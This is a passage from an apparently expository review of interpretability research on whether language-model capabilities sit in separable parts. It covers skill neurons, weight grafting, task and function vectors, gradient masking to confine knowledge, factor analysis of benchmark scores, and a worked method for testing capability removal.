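In *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) looked for neurons that hold the skill for a task. They adapted RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to each of seven classification tasks by prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains only a few extra vectors placed before the text. They then measured each neuron's activation on those vectors, and took a value above the neuron's average as a prediction of one label and a value below it as a prediction of the other.

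On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, the best single neuron had 91.6% accuracy, compared with 91.8% for the whole prompt-tuned model. On tweets with three possible labels, a classifier using the best neurons had only 56% accuracy, compared with 70% for the whole model.

A neuron's activation can correlate with an answer without helping to produce it, so they also added random noise to the neurons' activations. Noise in the top skill neurons reduced accuracy on the tweets much more than noise in random neurons. Neurons found with film reviews also mattered more for the tweets than neurons found with unrelated tasks. The neurons therefore help with sentiment in more than one dataset, although every task in the study required choosing a label.

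A pruning experiment came closest to testing whether a small set of neurons is enough for a task. Wang and colleagues froze 98% of the neurons in the top nine of RoBERTa's 12 layers at their average activations and left the top-ranked 2% active. With prompt tuning, this model scored 89.3% on SST-2 and 70.0% on MNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither), compared with 91.8% and 76.8% for the full model. But the attention heads and the lowest three layers were intact, so a model with a random 2% left active might also have scored fairly well.

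Wang and colleagues traced the skills to pre-training, the initial training on raw text, though they didn't move the neurons into another model. With random, untrained vectors in front of the text, the best neuron still classified 78.1% of the SST-2 sentences correctly, compared with 52.8% in a network with random weights. So pre-training had already produced neurons that track sentiment, and prompt tuning mostly made use of them.

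### Copying a few thousand weights

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, did move something. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on a task, then copied a small share of the new weights into the original model:

$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \gamma \odot \theta_{\text{ft}} + (1-\gamma) \odot \theta_{\text{pre}} .$$

Here $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ is the list of original weights, $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ is the list after fine-tuning, and $\gamma$ has a 1 for every weight to copy and a 0 for every weight to leave. $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Unlike Huang and colleagues, who trained the neurons they had located, Panigrahi and colleagues left the copied values unchanged. To choose $\gamma$, they started from the weights that had changed most and adjusted the selection until the grafted model did well on the task.

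Grafting fewer than 8,500 weights, or 0.01%, was enough to come close to full fine-tuning. With the larger training sets, grafted models averaged 91.3% on single-sentence tasks and 80.9% on two-sentence tasks, compared with 92% and 84.3% after full fine-tuning. The paper's figure of over 95% of performance recovered is slightly generous, because it includes the points that guessing would earn. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, the grafted model scores 84.7% and the fine-tuned model 88.0%. Guessing would score 50%, so the graft keeps 34.7 of the 38 points above chance, or 91%.

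Whether a small graft can carry a skill also depends on the training method. Panigrahi and colleagues found no small graft that worked well when they fine-tuned on one task with AdamW, a widely used training algorithm. Small grafts worked again when they added a penalty on the total change in the weights. So two fine-tuned models can be equally good at a task even if the skill can be copied in a few thousand weights from only one of them.

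The grafts worked on the tasks used to find them and on a few closely related tasks. In a model fine-tuned on eight datasets at once, the graft for film reviews also helped with customer reviews, but grafts did little for unrelated tasks. One exception was the QNLI graft, which helped with judging whether two questions mean the same thing, perhaps because both tasks have questions in their input. Combining the grafts for several tasks kept about 70% of the gains on those tasks.

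Elicitation is the more likely explanation for most of this. Grafts worked nearly as well when the donor was trained on very little data, averaging 87.7% on the single-sentence tasks. A network could not learn to read English reviews from so few examples, so the copied weights must rely on what the original model had already learned about language. They may do little more than connect that knowledge to the right labels.

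### Adding a whole fine-tuning

A task vector keeps the whole change. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined it as the difference between the weights after and before fine-tuning, and added it to a model with a scaling factor $\lambda$:

$$\tau_t = \theta_{\text{ft}}^t - \theta_{\text{pre}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \lambda \tau_t .$$

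Adding a task vector to the original model with $\lambda = 1$ gives back the fine-tuned model, so it shows nothing new. The informative experiments subtract the vector, combine it with others or apply it to a different task.

Ilharco and colleagues made GPT-2 Large less toxic by fine-tuning it on toxic comments and subtracting the resulting vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same size changed neither figure. Subtraction is a form of removal, like the low-rank changes in SCALPEL, and gives the same kind of evidence.

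They tested addition on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using eight image classification tasks. A model with two task vectors added kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two models fine-tuned separately, and a model with all eight kept 91.2%. The vectors for different tasks were nearly at right angles to each other, which may be why they interfered so little. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) gives a related explanation. It assumes a property it calls cross-task linearity, under which adding two task vectors roughly adds the features that the two fine-tuned models compute.

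The vectors for handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs, which all involve recognising digits, were among the furthest from being at right angles to each other. Fine-tuning on tasks that share a capability therefore seems to change the weights in more similar directions. This similarity is measured across the full set of weights, so it doesn't show that digit recognition is confined to a small part of the network.

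Task vectors can also help with tasks that supplied no labelled data. To build a vector for judging the sentiment of Yelp reviews, Ilharco and colleagues took one for Amazon reviews and added the difference between two vectors from training on unlabelled text:

$$\hat\tau_{\text{Yelp, sentiment}} = \tau_{\text{Amazon, sentiment}} + \left(\tau_{\text{Yelp, text}} - \tau_{\text{Amazon, text}}\right).$$

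A small T5 model edited with this vector arithmetic scored 89.9% on Yelp, compared with 88.6% for a model fine-tuned only on Amazon reviews and 91.1% for one fine-tuned on Yelp itself. Most of the transfer therefore came from the Amazon training, and the arithmetic added only 1.3 points. Both datasets also require the same judgement about reviews, so the experiment tests whether a vector generalises beyond its dataset, not whether it carries a capability into a different kind of task.

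All the models in these experiments started from the same pre-trained weights. In two models trained separately, the weight in a given position can have different roles, so adding one model's change to the other is usually not useful. A task vector therefore generally works only with the pre-trained model it was computed from and that model's descendants.

### A vector that starts a procedure

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, moved activations instead of weights. If a prompt lists several words with their opposites and ends with a new word, a language model can often give the opposite of that word without any training. To find which attention heads carry the information about the task, they did the following:

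1. They ran the model on many such prompts and recorded each head's average output at the last token.
2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompts no longer showed any consistent task.
3. They replaced one head's output on a shuffled prompt with its average from step 1 and measured how far the probability of the right answer rose.
4. They kept the heads with the largest effect across all tasks, and added up those heads' average outputs for one task. The sum is that task's *function vector*.

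For GPT-J, Todd and colleagues built the vector from the outputs of only ten attention heads. They added it to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network, using prompts that contained a query but no examples. Average accuracy on six tasks, including opposites, capitals and French translation, rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

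The vectors also worked in other formats. Adding the antonym vector raised the rate at which GPT-J completed "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the opposite of x from 0.3% to 67.7%. The French vector, which came from single words, sometimes made the model translate the whole sentence. So a function vector is specific to one task but works across formats. The heads that produce it contribute to many tasks, partly because the method ranks heads by their average effect over all tasks.

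These experiments bring out capabilities the model already has rather than installing new ones. Todd and colleagues add the same vector whichever country the question names, so the knowledge that Ottawa is the capital of Canada and Paris the capital of France must come from the model receiving the vector, not from the vector itself. They describe the vector as a trigger for a procedure that the model then carries out. In their main tests, they kept only queries that the model could already answer when given ten examples, so the scores show how much of a known ability the vector can bring out.

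In one experiment, they dropped this filter and combined vectors for operations on lists. They took the vector for "give the capital of the first country", added the one for "copy the last item" and subtracted the one for "copy the first item". The result should make the model give the capital of the last country.

| Task on the last item of a list | Accuracy with ten examples | Vector taken from the task itself | Combined vector |
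|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Capitalise the word | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Past tense of a verb | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| French translation | 45% | 16% | 6% |

The first row supports the shared-parts view, because choosing an item and transforming it behave like separate operations there. In the other rows, the combination often fails. GPT-J scored only 32% in the first row with ten examples, but a vector built from its own activations nearly doubled that score. A low score with a reasonable prompt therefore doesn't prove that the recipient lacked an ability before someone tried to install it.

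### Transferring reasoning

Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025) asked the same question about reasoning, which is more plausibly a capability than naming opposites is. In *Reasoning Vectors*, they started with two Qwen2.5 models that had the same initial weights. One had learned by imitating worked answers, and the other by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. They subtracted the first model's weights from the second's and added the difference to a compatible model tuned to follow instructions. This 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 4.9% on GSM8K, 4.3% on the programming problems in HumanEval and 12.3% on BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed set of difficult tasks. Subtracting the difference instead lowered the GSM8K score by 11.8%.

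The gains on different kinds of problem suggest that the vector carries something broader than one task. It could be a tendency to write out more steps or check them, which would help with both maths and code without adding any mathematical skill. This could be tested by comparing it with a vector from a model trained only to write longer answers. If that vector raised the scores by as much, the reasoning vector would be having much the same effect as a prompt that asks for longer answers.

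Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested elicitation more directly. They took base models, which had no special training in reasoning, and added directions to their activations at suitable moments to trigger particular reasoning steps. In the best case, this closed 91% of the gap to a trained reasoning model on maths problems, without changing any weights and while intervening on only 12% of the tokens. This suggests that reasoning training mostly taught the other model when to use steps that the base model could already produce. Much of the ability was therefore present in the base model. But the result doesn't show that the base model could reason equally well alone, because choosing when to use each step is part of solving a problem, and it had help with that.

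Repeated sampling gives another check. Suppose a recipient solves a problem in 5% of attempts. In 64 independent attempts, it will succeed at least once with probability $1 - 0.95^{64}$, or about 96%. If a transferred vector raises its success rate on the first attempt but solves no problem that the recipient never solved in many attempts, it has probably made existing solutions more likely. (The check needs free answers, because 64 guesses at a multiple-choice question will almost always include the right one.)

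A cleaner design would use an ability that the recipient can't already have. Researchers could invent an operation on numbers, train a donor to perform it, and transfer the resulting change to a copy that has never seen it. The copy should then apply the operation to new numbers, both in word problems and in plain calculations. Success would show that the change is enough to install the operation in that model, though the model might still rely heavily on its existing arithmetic to perform it.

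### Confining an ability during training

Researchers can try to create a separate part for a capability instead of searching for one. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for controlling which data can change which parts of a network. In normal training, the gradient from every example can update every weight. Gradient routing multiplies the gradient by a mask that depends on the example. A zero in the mask stops that example from updating the part of the network behind it, but the forward pass, in which the network computes its output, is unchanged.

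Cloud and colleagues showed the effect in a small experiment with handwritten digits. They trained a network to compress each image into 32 numbers and rebuild the image from them, routing the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the last 16. They then trained a separate decoder on the last 16 numbers alone. It could rebuild the digits 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced nearly the same image every time. This split doesn't happen by default, because a network trained only on one set of digits can normally rebuild the other set quite well.

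They also found that routing a few examples can draw the effects of related ones into the same part of the network, which they call *absorption*. In a language model with 303 million parameters, they routed only the word "California" to one dimension of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, the words most closely aligned with that dimension also included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. Absorption matters because nobody can label all the data that teaches an ability. If a developer filters out the labelled examples, the whole network still learns from the unlabelled ones. If the developer routes the labelled examples instead, the effects of the unlabelled ones may also move into the reserved part.

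Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version, selective gradient masking. They reserve some attention heads and neurons in every layer for the data they want to confine, and treat three kinds of text differently:

- text labelled as the target updates only the reserved weights;
- text labelled as ordinary passes through the network with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest learns to work without them;
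- unlabelled text trains the whole network normally.

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero for good.

In their first test, they trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, reserving one attention head in 32 and 64 neurons in 2,048 for Spanish. Whenever they left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled, to imitate poor labelling, removing the reserved weights made the model worse at Spanish than filtering out the labelled stories did. It also made the model somewhat worse at English than filtering did.

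Shilov and colleagues measured *leakage*, or how much the rest of the network learned from unlabelled Spanish. Leakage fell consistently as they increased the model size from 8 to 64 million parameters. The trend is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about leakage in models the size of those in earlier experiments, which had 7 and 8 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as the largest model here.

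They then trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and confined its biology knowledge to part of the network. The model needed 6% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same performance on other subjects. At equal performance on those subjects, it was worse at biology than models trained on filtered data. To test whether the biology knowledge was gone or only suppressed, they trained the models on biology again and measured how much text it took to reach the normal level.

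| How they removed biology | Biology text needed to relearn it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, then an unlearning method (RMU) | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |

The distinction between installing and eliciting a capability has a counterpart in removing knowledge and suppressing it. RMU, which fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its internal activity on a subject, seems to leave much of the biology knowledge in place, since a little training brings it back. After masking, the model needs about as much text to relearn the subject as a model that saw very little of it in training, which suggests that the reserved weights held most of the knowledge.

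However, biology and Spanish are imperfect tests of whether a capability can be confined, because biology on Wikipedia is largely a collection of knowledge items, and Spanish combines a vocabulary with a grammar. The results show that developers can confine a domain of text. Confining arithmetic would be harder, since sums appear in recipes, histories and football reports, and the rest of the network would probably learn to do them too. The evidence would be convincing if, after the reserved part was removed, the model failed at sums in all these settings but still understood the texts.

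Imposed separation is also no evidence that ordinary training separates abilities, but one result gives a hint that it might. Training on unlabelled Spanish stories could update any weight, but it mainly updated the reserved ones. Once part of a network has a head start on an ability, later learning may therefore concentrate there without further help. The masks created the head start in this experiment, though ordinary training might produce one by chance.

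Models with a capability deliberately built into one part could still help show whether ordinary models have such a part, because researchers know where it is. They could test whether the searches for neurons, heads and circuits find it. If a method misses the built-in part, its failure to find one in an ordinary model is weak evidence that none exists.

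## What patterns in test scores show about capabilities

The experiments so far all needed access to a model's weights or activations, but researchers can also look for capabilities using only test scores. If models that do well on one maths test also do well on another, but not especially well on a test of film reviews, a single ability may explain both maths scores. With the scores of many models on many tests, researchers can look for a few abilities that account for most of the differences between models.

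The usual tool for finding patterns in test scores is *factor analysis*, which psychologists developed to study people. Its algebra works on any table of scores. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) applies the method to language models, with tasks in place of test questions and models in place of the people answering them. The paper describes the analogy as mathematical rather than cognitive.

### Sixteen scores from two abilities

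Suppose four models take four tests, with these invented scores.

| Model | Sums | Word problems | Capitals | Book authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 90 | 65 |
| B | 80 | 60 | 50 | 35 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 90 | 65 |
| D | 40 | 30 | 50 | 35 |

The models that score high on sums also score high on word problems, and the models that score high on capitals also score high on authors. But a model's score on sums doesn't help predict its score on capitals. Two hidden numbers per model are enough to reproduce the table. Let $f_1$ be +1 for A and B and −1 for C and D, and let $f_2$ be +1 for A and C and −1 for B and D. Then the score on sums is $60 + 20f_1$, on word problems $50 + 15f_1 + 5f_2$, on capitals $70 + 20f_2$, and on authors $50 + 15f_2$.

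The hidden numbers are called *factors*, and their multipliers are *loadings*. In general, the score of model $i$ on test $j$ is

$$x_{ij} = \mu_j + \sum_k L_{jk} f_{ik} + e_{ij} ,$$

where $\mu_j$ is the test's average, $L_{jk}$ is its loading on factor $k$, and $e_{ij}$ is whatever the factors don't explain, including noise. The software gets only the scores and has to estimate everything else.

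Word problems load on both factors, as one would expect if they require some recall as well as arithmetic. Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) make the same point about real tests in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, which sorts the capabilities that researchers study into 14 domains and 91 narrower skills. They note that a task may draw on several capabilities, and that different tasks may draw on the same one. A model could therefore score low on a reasoning test because it reasons poorly or because it loses track of something earlier in the text.

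Two descriptions fit the table equally well. In the first, $f_1$ looks like arithmetic and $f_2$ looks like recall, which suggests a separate part of the network for each. For the second, let $g = f_1 + f_2$ and $d = f_1 - f_2$. Sums are then $60 + 10g + 10d$ and capitals are $70 + 10g - 10d$. All four tests load positively on $g$, which looks like general ability and suggests a part that serves everything, while $d$ looks like a leaning towards arithmetic over recall. The scores don't determine which description is right, so the software follows a convention, typically choosing the description that gives each test only a few large loadings.

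### Three factors, or one

*AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extremes. Each benchmark might measure a separate ability, unrelated to the others, or all of them might measure a single general ability. Published results fall in between, mostly closer to the second.

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.56. Some pairs were much closer, such as GSM8K and MATH at 0.96, while GSM8K and HellaSwag correlated at 0.50. Three factors explained 82% of the variation in scores (33%, 31% and 17%, rounded). Burnell and colleagues called them comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The statistical fit was poor, as they expected with so few models, but a second method better suited to small samples found much the same factors.

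There is some reason to doubt that the reasoning factor measures reasoning. The tests with the highest loadings on it are TruthfulQA and BBQ, a test of social bias, both ahead of GSM8K. Burnell and colleagues suggest that these tests require a model to reason instead of relying on stored knowledge. However, two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT score 3.58 and 3.11 on this factor, and no other model scores above 1.04. These two models account for about 78% of the variation in the factor, calculated by squaring and adding up the published scores. The factor therefore mostly describes what two closely related models did better than the other 27. That could be reasoning, but they were also the largest models in the set trained both to follow instructions and on human feedback.

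*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. This method is closely related to factor analysis but doesn't model a separate error term for each test. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three explained about 97%. If the eight benchmarks had been unrelated and equally variable, three components would have explained only 37.5%.

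The first component is roughly an average of all the scores. The second emphasises maths and code, and the third programming. Components like these let Ruan and colleagues predict GPT-4's performance on complex agent tasks from the results of weaker models. So the components are useful for forecasting, whether or not anything inside a model corresponds to them.

Later studies with more models also found a large general factor. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found one that explained 65.6% of the variation across 591 models. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, report one across 156 models and ten benchmarks, but argue that such benchmarks miss more basic abilities. In one of their own tests, a model searches boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid reopening the empty ones. GPT-5 scored 0.631 with images alone and 0.989 with images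 and text. A factor analysis can reveal such a weakness only if one of its tests measures it.

### Is the general factor just size?

Larger models trained on more text do better at almost everything. This alone would make scores on unrelated tests rise together, just as vocabulary and running speed rise together among children between five and fifteen. A factor analysis of the children's results would find a general factor corresponding to age.

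Ruan and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Within most model families, the first component rises almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) argues that the general factor is largely a proxy for model size. The study covers 4,395 models and 19 difficult tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard collection. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns controlled for the number of parameters. Size therefore accounts for some of the correlation, but most of it remains.

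A standard factor analysis of these scores produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the factors explained. Kearns then fitted a statistical model that includes the language models' size and also rescales the scores, to allow for an S-shaped relationship between ability and accuracy. This produced three main factors instead of one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that including size shows the general factor to be illusory, but the rescaling seems to have broken it up. Another version in the same study rescales the scores without including size, and its three main factors account for 41%, 37% and 14%, so adding size changed little.

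The three new factors may not be separate abilities either. All of them grow with model size, and each starts to rise at a larger size than the one before. The first has high loadings on simple tasks such as counting objects, and the third on harder ones such as tracking objects as they change hands. An easy test mainly separates small models from one another, because large models all do well on it, and a hard test mainly separates large ones. Tests may therefore group into factors by difficulty even if they all measure the same ability.

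Differences in training text and the tasks' shared format could also explain the remaining correlation, without a general ability. Models with the same number of parameters can still differ in the amount and quality of their training text, which can affect every score. All 19 tasks are multiple choice, and the evaluation takes the letter to which the model gives the highest probability. One attention head in Llama-3.2-3B seems to match answers to letters, and a model that does this badly would get low scores on all 19 tasks.

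### Thomson's dice

Even if researchers could remove every effect of size, training and format, a general factor wouldn't show that the tests share a common ability. In psychology, Charles Spearman had proposed that a general ability explains why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Using dice to imitate test scores, Thomson (1916) argued in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor* that Spearman's evidence was equally consistent with there being no such ability.

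A small version of the idea needs four dice, A to D. Each throw of all four stands for one model, and each test score is the sum of three dice:

| Test | Dice in the sum |
|---|---|
| 1 | B, C, D |
| 2 | A, C, D |
| 3 | A, B, D |
| 4 | A, B, C |

Any two tests share two of their three dice, so over many throws their scores correlate at 2/3, or about 0.67. A single general factor fits these correlations perfectly, even though no die counts towards all four tests. On standardised scores, the factor's loading on every test is $\sqrt{2/3}$, or about 0.82, and it explains 67% of the variation.

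Ilić and Gignac's general factor has an average loading of 0.81 and explains 65.6% of the variation, close to the figures for the dice tests. The match is a coincidence, since tests that shared fewer dice would have given lower figures. But the dice tests show that a factor as strong as Ilić and Gignac's can arise without any element common to all the tests.

*A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) revived Thomson's theory that each test draws on some of a large number of small elements, or "bonds". This closely resembles the view that capabilities are combinations of shared operations. If each task uses a different selection of operations, and better models perform most operations better, the scores will correlate and a general factor will appear. The capability-level hypothesis can also explain these correlations, so they don't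 favour either view.

An intervention could show whether the correlations come from a single common element or from several dice that each affect only some of the tests. Fixing die A at zero lowers the scores on tests 2, 3 and 4 but not on test 1, and removing any other die likewise leaves one test's score unchanged. Removing a single common element would lower all four scores.

### Differences between models and parts within one

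Correlations in test scores across models show how models differ, but whether capabilities are separable depends on how a single model is built. Scores on two tests can correlate across models even if each model uses separate mechanisms for them, and can fail to correlate even if the mechanisms are shared.

Suppose every model has separate parts for arithmetic and facts. If developers enlarge both parts when they build bigger models, scores on arithmetic and factual tests will rise together, and a factor analysis will show one general ability even though the models have two separate ones. Now suppose every model has the same part for reading numbers, and it works equally well in all of them. This part will cause no differences in scores between models, so no factor will correspond to it, even though removing it would ruin scores on every test that involves numbers.

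In Burnell and colleagues' data, scores on GSM8K and MMLU correlate at 0.85. But the five maths heads that Bair and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B matter a great deal for GSM8K and very little for the general benchmarks, which include MMLU, so those heads can't be the main reason the scores correlate. Both tests may still rely on other parts of the model, such as the universal heads that Bair and colleagues excluded from their lists, or the correlation may come mostly from model size and training.

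Researchers can still use test scores to propose capabilities to look for. Kearns describes the results as purely observational and suggests following them up by intervening on circuits. Fang and colleagues likewise say that ablations should test the relations in their taxonomy. Researchers can use a factor to predict which tasks will fail together when they remove part of a single model. Burnell and colleagues' reasoning factor, for example, predicts that a part the model needs for GSM8K will also matter for MATH and BBQ, and less for HellaSwag. If MATH failed along with GSM8K but BBQ didn't, the part would look more like one for maths than for reasoning. The factor might then have grouped BBQ with the maths tests only because the same two models did well on all of them.

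Researchers could also run the factor analysis on damaged copies of a single model. Burnell and colleagues suggest using ablated models to obtain more data. Copies of one model would also have the same training and almost the same size, so differences in training or size could not explain why two scores rise and fall together. Bair and colleagues already produce such copies in their search, but they test each one on a single dataset. Giving every copy all the tests would show which scores fall together.

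A general factor would probably appear here too, because a copy that had lost a universal head would do badly on nearly every test. The researcher could leave those copies out, or compare only copies that predict ordinary text about equally well. Thomson's objection would still apply to the remaining factors, because overlapping sets of heads could produce them. But the researcher would know which heads each copy lacked, and could check whether removing the same heads lowered every score in a group.

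## How to test whether a capability is a separable unit

Bair and colleagues never reported how their maths heads affect performance on code, and Huang and colleagues erased maths neurons from a model that already scored zero on maths. In both cases, the missing result would have been more informative than a larger model or a better search method. A good test therefore starts with choosing what to measure. The researcher defines the capability, builds the set of tests, searches for the part, and only then removes it. This order matters because someone who sees the damage first can usually define a capability to fit it.

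### Define the capability before looking inside

Bair and colleagues count as a capability any behaviour that doesn't rely solely on factual knowledge or memorisation. This definition is broad enough to include long division, rhyming and matching a multiple-choice answer to the letter C. A more useful definition lists which tasks need the capability and which don't, with a reason for each. For example, plain sums and word problems would need arithmetic, while translation would not. The researcher then writes down which tests should fail together if arithmetic is a unit.

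The tasks must also require the capability they are meant to test. Suppose a multiple-choice question offers 57, 61, 48 and 92 as answers to 23 + 34. Only one option ends in 7, so a model can find it by adding 3 and 4 and ignoring the tens. Including wrong options such as 47 and 67 removes that shortcut.

### Cross it with items, tasks and formats

Suppose the researcher wants to compare arithmetic with translation from English to French. The arithmetic tasks are plain sums and word problems, and the translation tasks are single words and whole sentences. Each task comes in two formats, free text and multiple choice with four lettered options, which makes eight kinds of test.

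The knowledge items also need to be split, with half of the number pairs used to search for the part and the other half used in the tests. If 23 + 34 is in the search half, 34 + 23 should be too, since a model that has memorised one may well get the other from it. Some of the sentences to translate should contain numbers, such as "Jane has 23 apples", so that disabling a part that only reads numbers would damage translation as well as sums.

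Without the second format, a difference between formats can be mistaken for a difference between capabilities. In their comparison on five tasks, Fu and colleagues scored the target by comparing the probabilities of two given answers, but scored the 24 held-out tasks by letting the model write its answers. An edit that disturbed only this comparison of probabilities would lower the target score but not the held-out scores, so it would look specific to the target.

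Suppose the researcher searches for the part using only plain sums in free text. The hypotheses predict these results when the part is missing.

| Test | Item-level | Task-level | Format-level | Capability-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sums, free text | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| New sums, free text | Survive | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| New sums, lettered options | Survive | Fail | Survive | Fail |
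| New word problems, free text | Survive | Survive | Fail | Fail |
| New word problems, lettered options | Survive | Survive | Survive | Fail |
| Translation, free text | Survive | Survive | Fail | Survive |
| Translation, lettered options | Survive | Survive | Survive | Survive |

Word problems with lettered options are the most useful test, because only the capability-level hypothesis predicts that the model will fail them when the part is disabled. Their items, task and format all differ from those used in the search for the part. If the model fails only on plain sums in free text, the part serves one task in one format.

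### Find the part, then freeze it

Nguyen and colleagues searched for attention heads whose removal improves a score, and the same search would suit this test. They switched off each head individually on one set of questions and kept the ten most promising. They then tried all 175 sets of up to three of those heads and chose the best set before testing it on fresh questions. The best of 175 sets will owe some of its score to luck, and testing it on fresh questions removes that advantage.

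The researcher should also decide before the final test how many parts of the model to remove, because removing enough of them harms everything. Results for one, two, five and ten heads are more informative than a single figure. A small effect may mean only that the search was short. When Bair and colleagues raised the number of evaluations in their search from 100 to 300, the damage from removing five maths heads grew from 40.6 to 52.4 points.

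The comparison sets should contain the same number of parts, from the same layers, with similar activity. Activity matters because, as Hanna and colleagues explain, some neurons have activations up to 20 times larger than others in their layer, and just storing those values less precisely can ruin a model. They criticise AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) for selecting "language network" neurons by how differently they responded to sentences and to lists of non-words. This method tends to pick very active neurons, so the damage from setting them to zero may have little to do with language, and a comparison with random neurons of ordinary activity wouldn't reveal this.

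One random set of heads isn't enough for comparison, as Xu found with the indirect-object task in OLMo 1B. Removing the heads that attend to the wrong name lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing a random set from the same layers raised it by 5. Xu called the difference essentially infinite. Across ten random sets, however, accuracy fell by 6.6 points on average, give or take 9.3, so the effect of removing the located heads was still clear but only about five times as large.

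Ten random sets are also rather few for a firm conclusion. If the located set is no different from the random ones, it still has a 1 in 11 chance of doing the most damage. With 99 random sets, that chance falls to 1 in 100.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher uses plain sums in free text to find five heads, removes them, and tests the model on new items. The last column gives the average over 99 matched random sets of heads.

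| Test | Intact | Five heads removed | Share lost | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums, free text | 90% | 27% | 70% | 85.5% |
| Sums, lettered options | 85% | 49% | 60% | 82% |
| Word problems, free text | 80% | 36% | 55% | 76% |
| Word problems, lettered options | 75% | 50% | 50% | 72.5% |
| Single words, free text | 90% | 81% | 10% | 85.5% |
| Single words, lettered options | 85% | 79% | 10% | 82% |
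| Sentences, free text | 80% | 72% | 10% | 76% |
| Sentences, lettered options | 75% | 70% | 10% | 72.5% |

The share lost corrects for guessing:

$$\text{share lost} = \frac{\text{score before} - \text{score after}}{\text{score before} - \text{score from guessing}} .$$

Guessing earns about 25% on questions with four options and almost nothing on free-text questions. A fall from 85% to 49% on multiple-choice arithmetic is therefore a loss of 36 of the 60 points above chance, or 60%. Measured the same way, the random sets reduce performance by 5% on every test.

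A simple selectivity score is

$$S = T - |C| ,$$

where $T$ is the average share lost on held-out tests of the target capability and $C$ is the average share lost on tests of the other capability, both after subtracting the loss from random sets. Sums in free text don't count towards $T$, because the researcher used that kind of test to find the heads. The other three arithmetic tests lose 55% on average, so $T$ is 50 points. Translation loses 10%, so $C$ is 5 points, and $S$ is 45.

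The specificity ratio that Barez and colleagues use would be 50/55 here, or 0.91. But it would also be 0.91 if removing the heads had almost no effect, lowering the arithmetic score by 1 point and the translation score by 0.1. The difference between the two losses doesn't have this problem.

The absolute value in the formula is there because removing a part can also raise a score. Nguyen and colleagues show how this can happen in a very small attention model that learns two tasks with equal weight. The first task should ignore an input $U$, while the second should multiply it by $a$. If the model uses one multiplier $w$ for both, the errors due to $U$ add up to

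$$w^2 + (w-a)^2 ,$$

which is smallest at $w = a/2$. Each task then has an error of $a^2/4$. In their model, training can put this compromise into a single head. Removing the head cuts the first task's error to zero and raises the second's to $a^2$. The head clearly affects both tasks, but without the absolute value, the improvement on the first would make it look *more* specific to the second.

The table's other averages show that the damage also depends on the task and the answer format. Sums lose 65% and word problems 52.5%, a difference of 12.5 points, and free text loses about 4 points more than lettered options. Both differences are much smaller than the gap of about 49 points between arithmetic and translation. So in this invented model, the effect of the five heads depends mostly on the capability, with somewhat larger losses on plain sums. Real results will probably be mixed too,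 and a researcher who has to choose a single row or column would lose that information.

Finally, the researcher measures perplexity on ordinary text. If removing the chosen heads raises perplexity much more than removing random heads does, the damage is partly general. A fairer comparison would then use sets of random heads large enough to raise perplexity equally.

### How general damage can look selective

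Suppose translation with lettered options had started at 28%, just above guessing, and that the removal halves everything the model can do beyond guessing. Sums in free text fall from 90% to 45%, while translation falls from 28% to 26.5%. Both abilities lost half, but the difference in the size of the falls makes it look as if the heads serve only arithmetic. Calculating the share lost doesn't help much in practice, because with 200 questions the sampling error on a score of 28% is about 3 points, twice the size of the fall. Both tasks therefore need to score well above the guessing level before the heads are removed.

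Unequal difficulty can produce the same illusion. In a standard model of test scores, the chance of a right answer depends on the gap $g$ between ability and difficulty:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}} .$$
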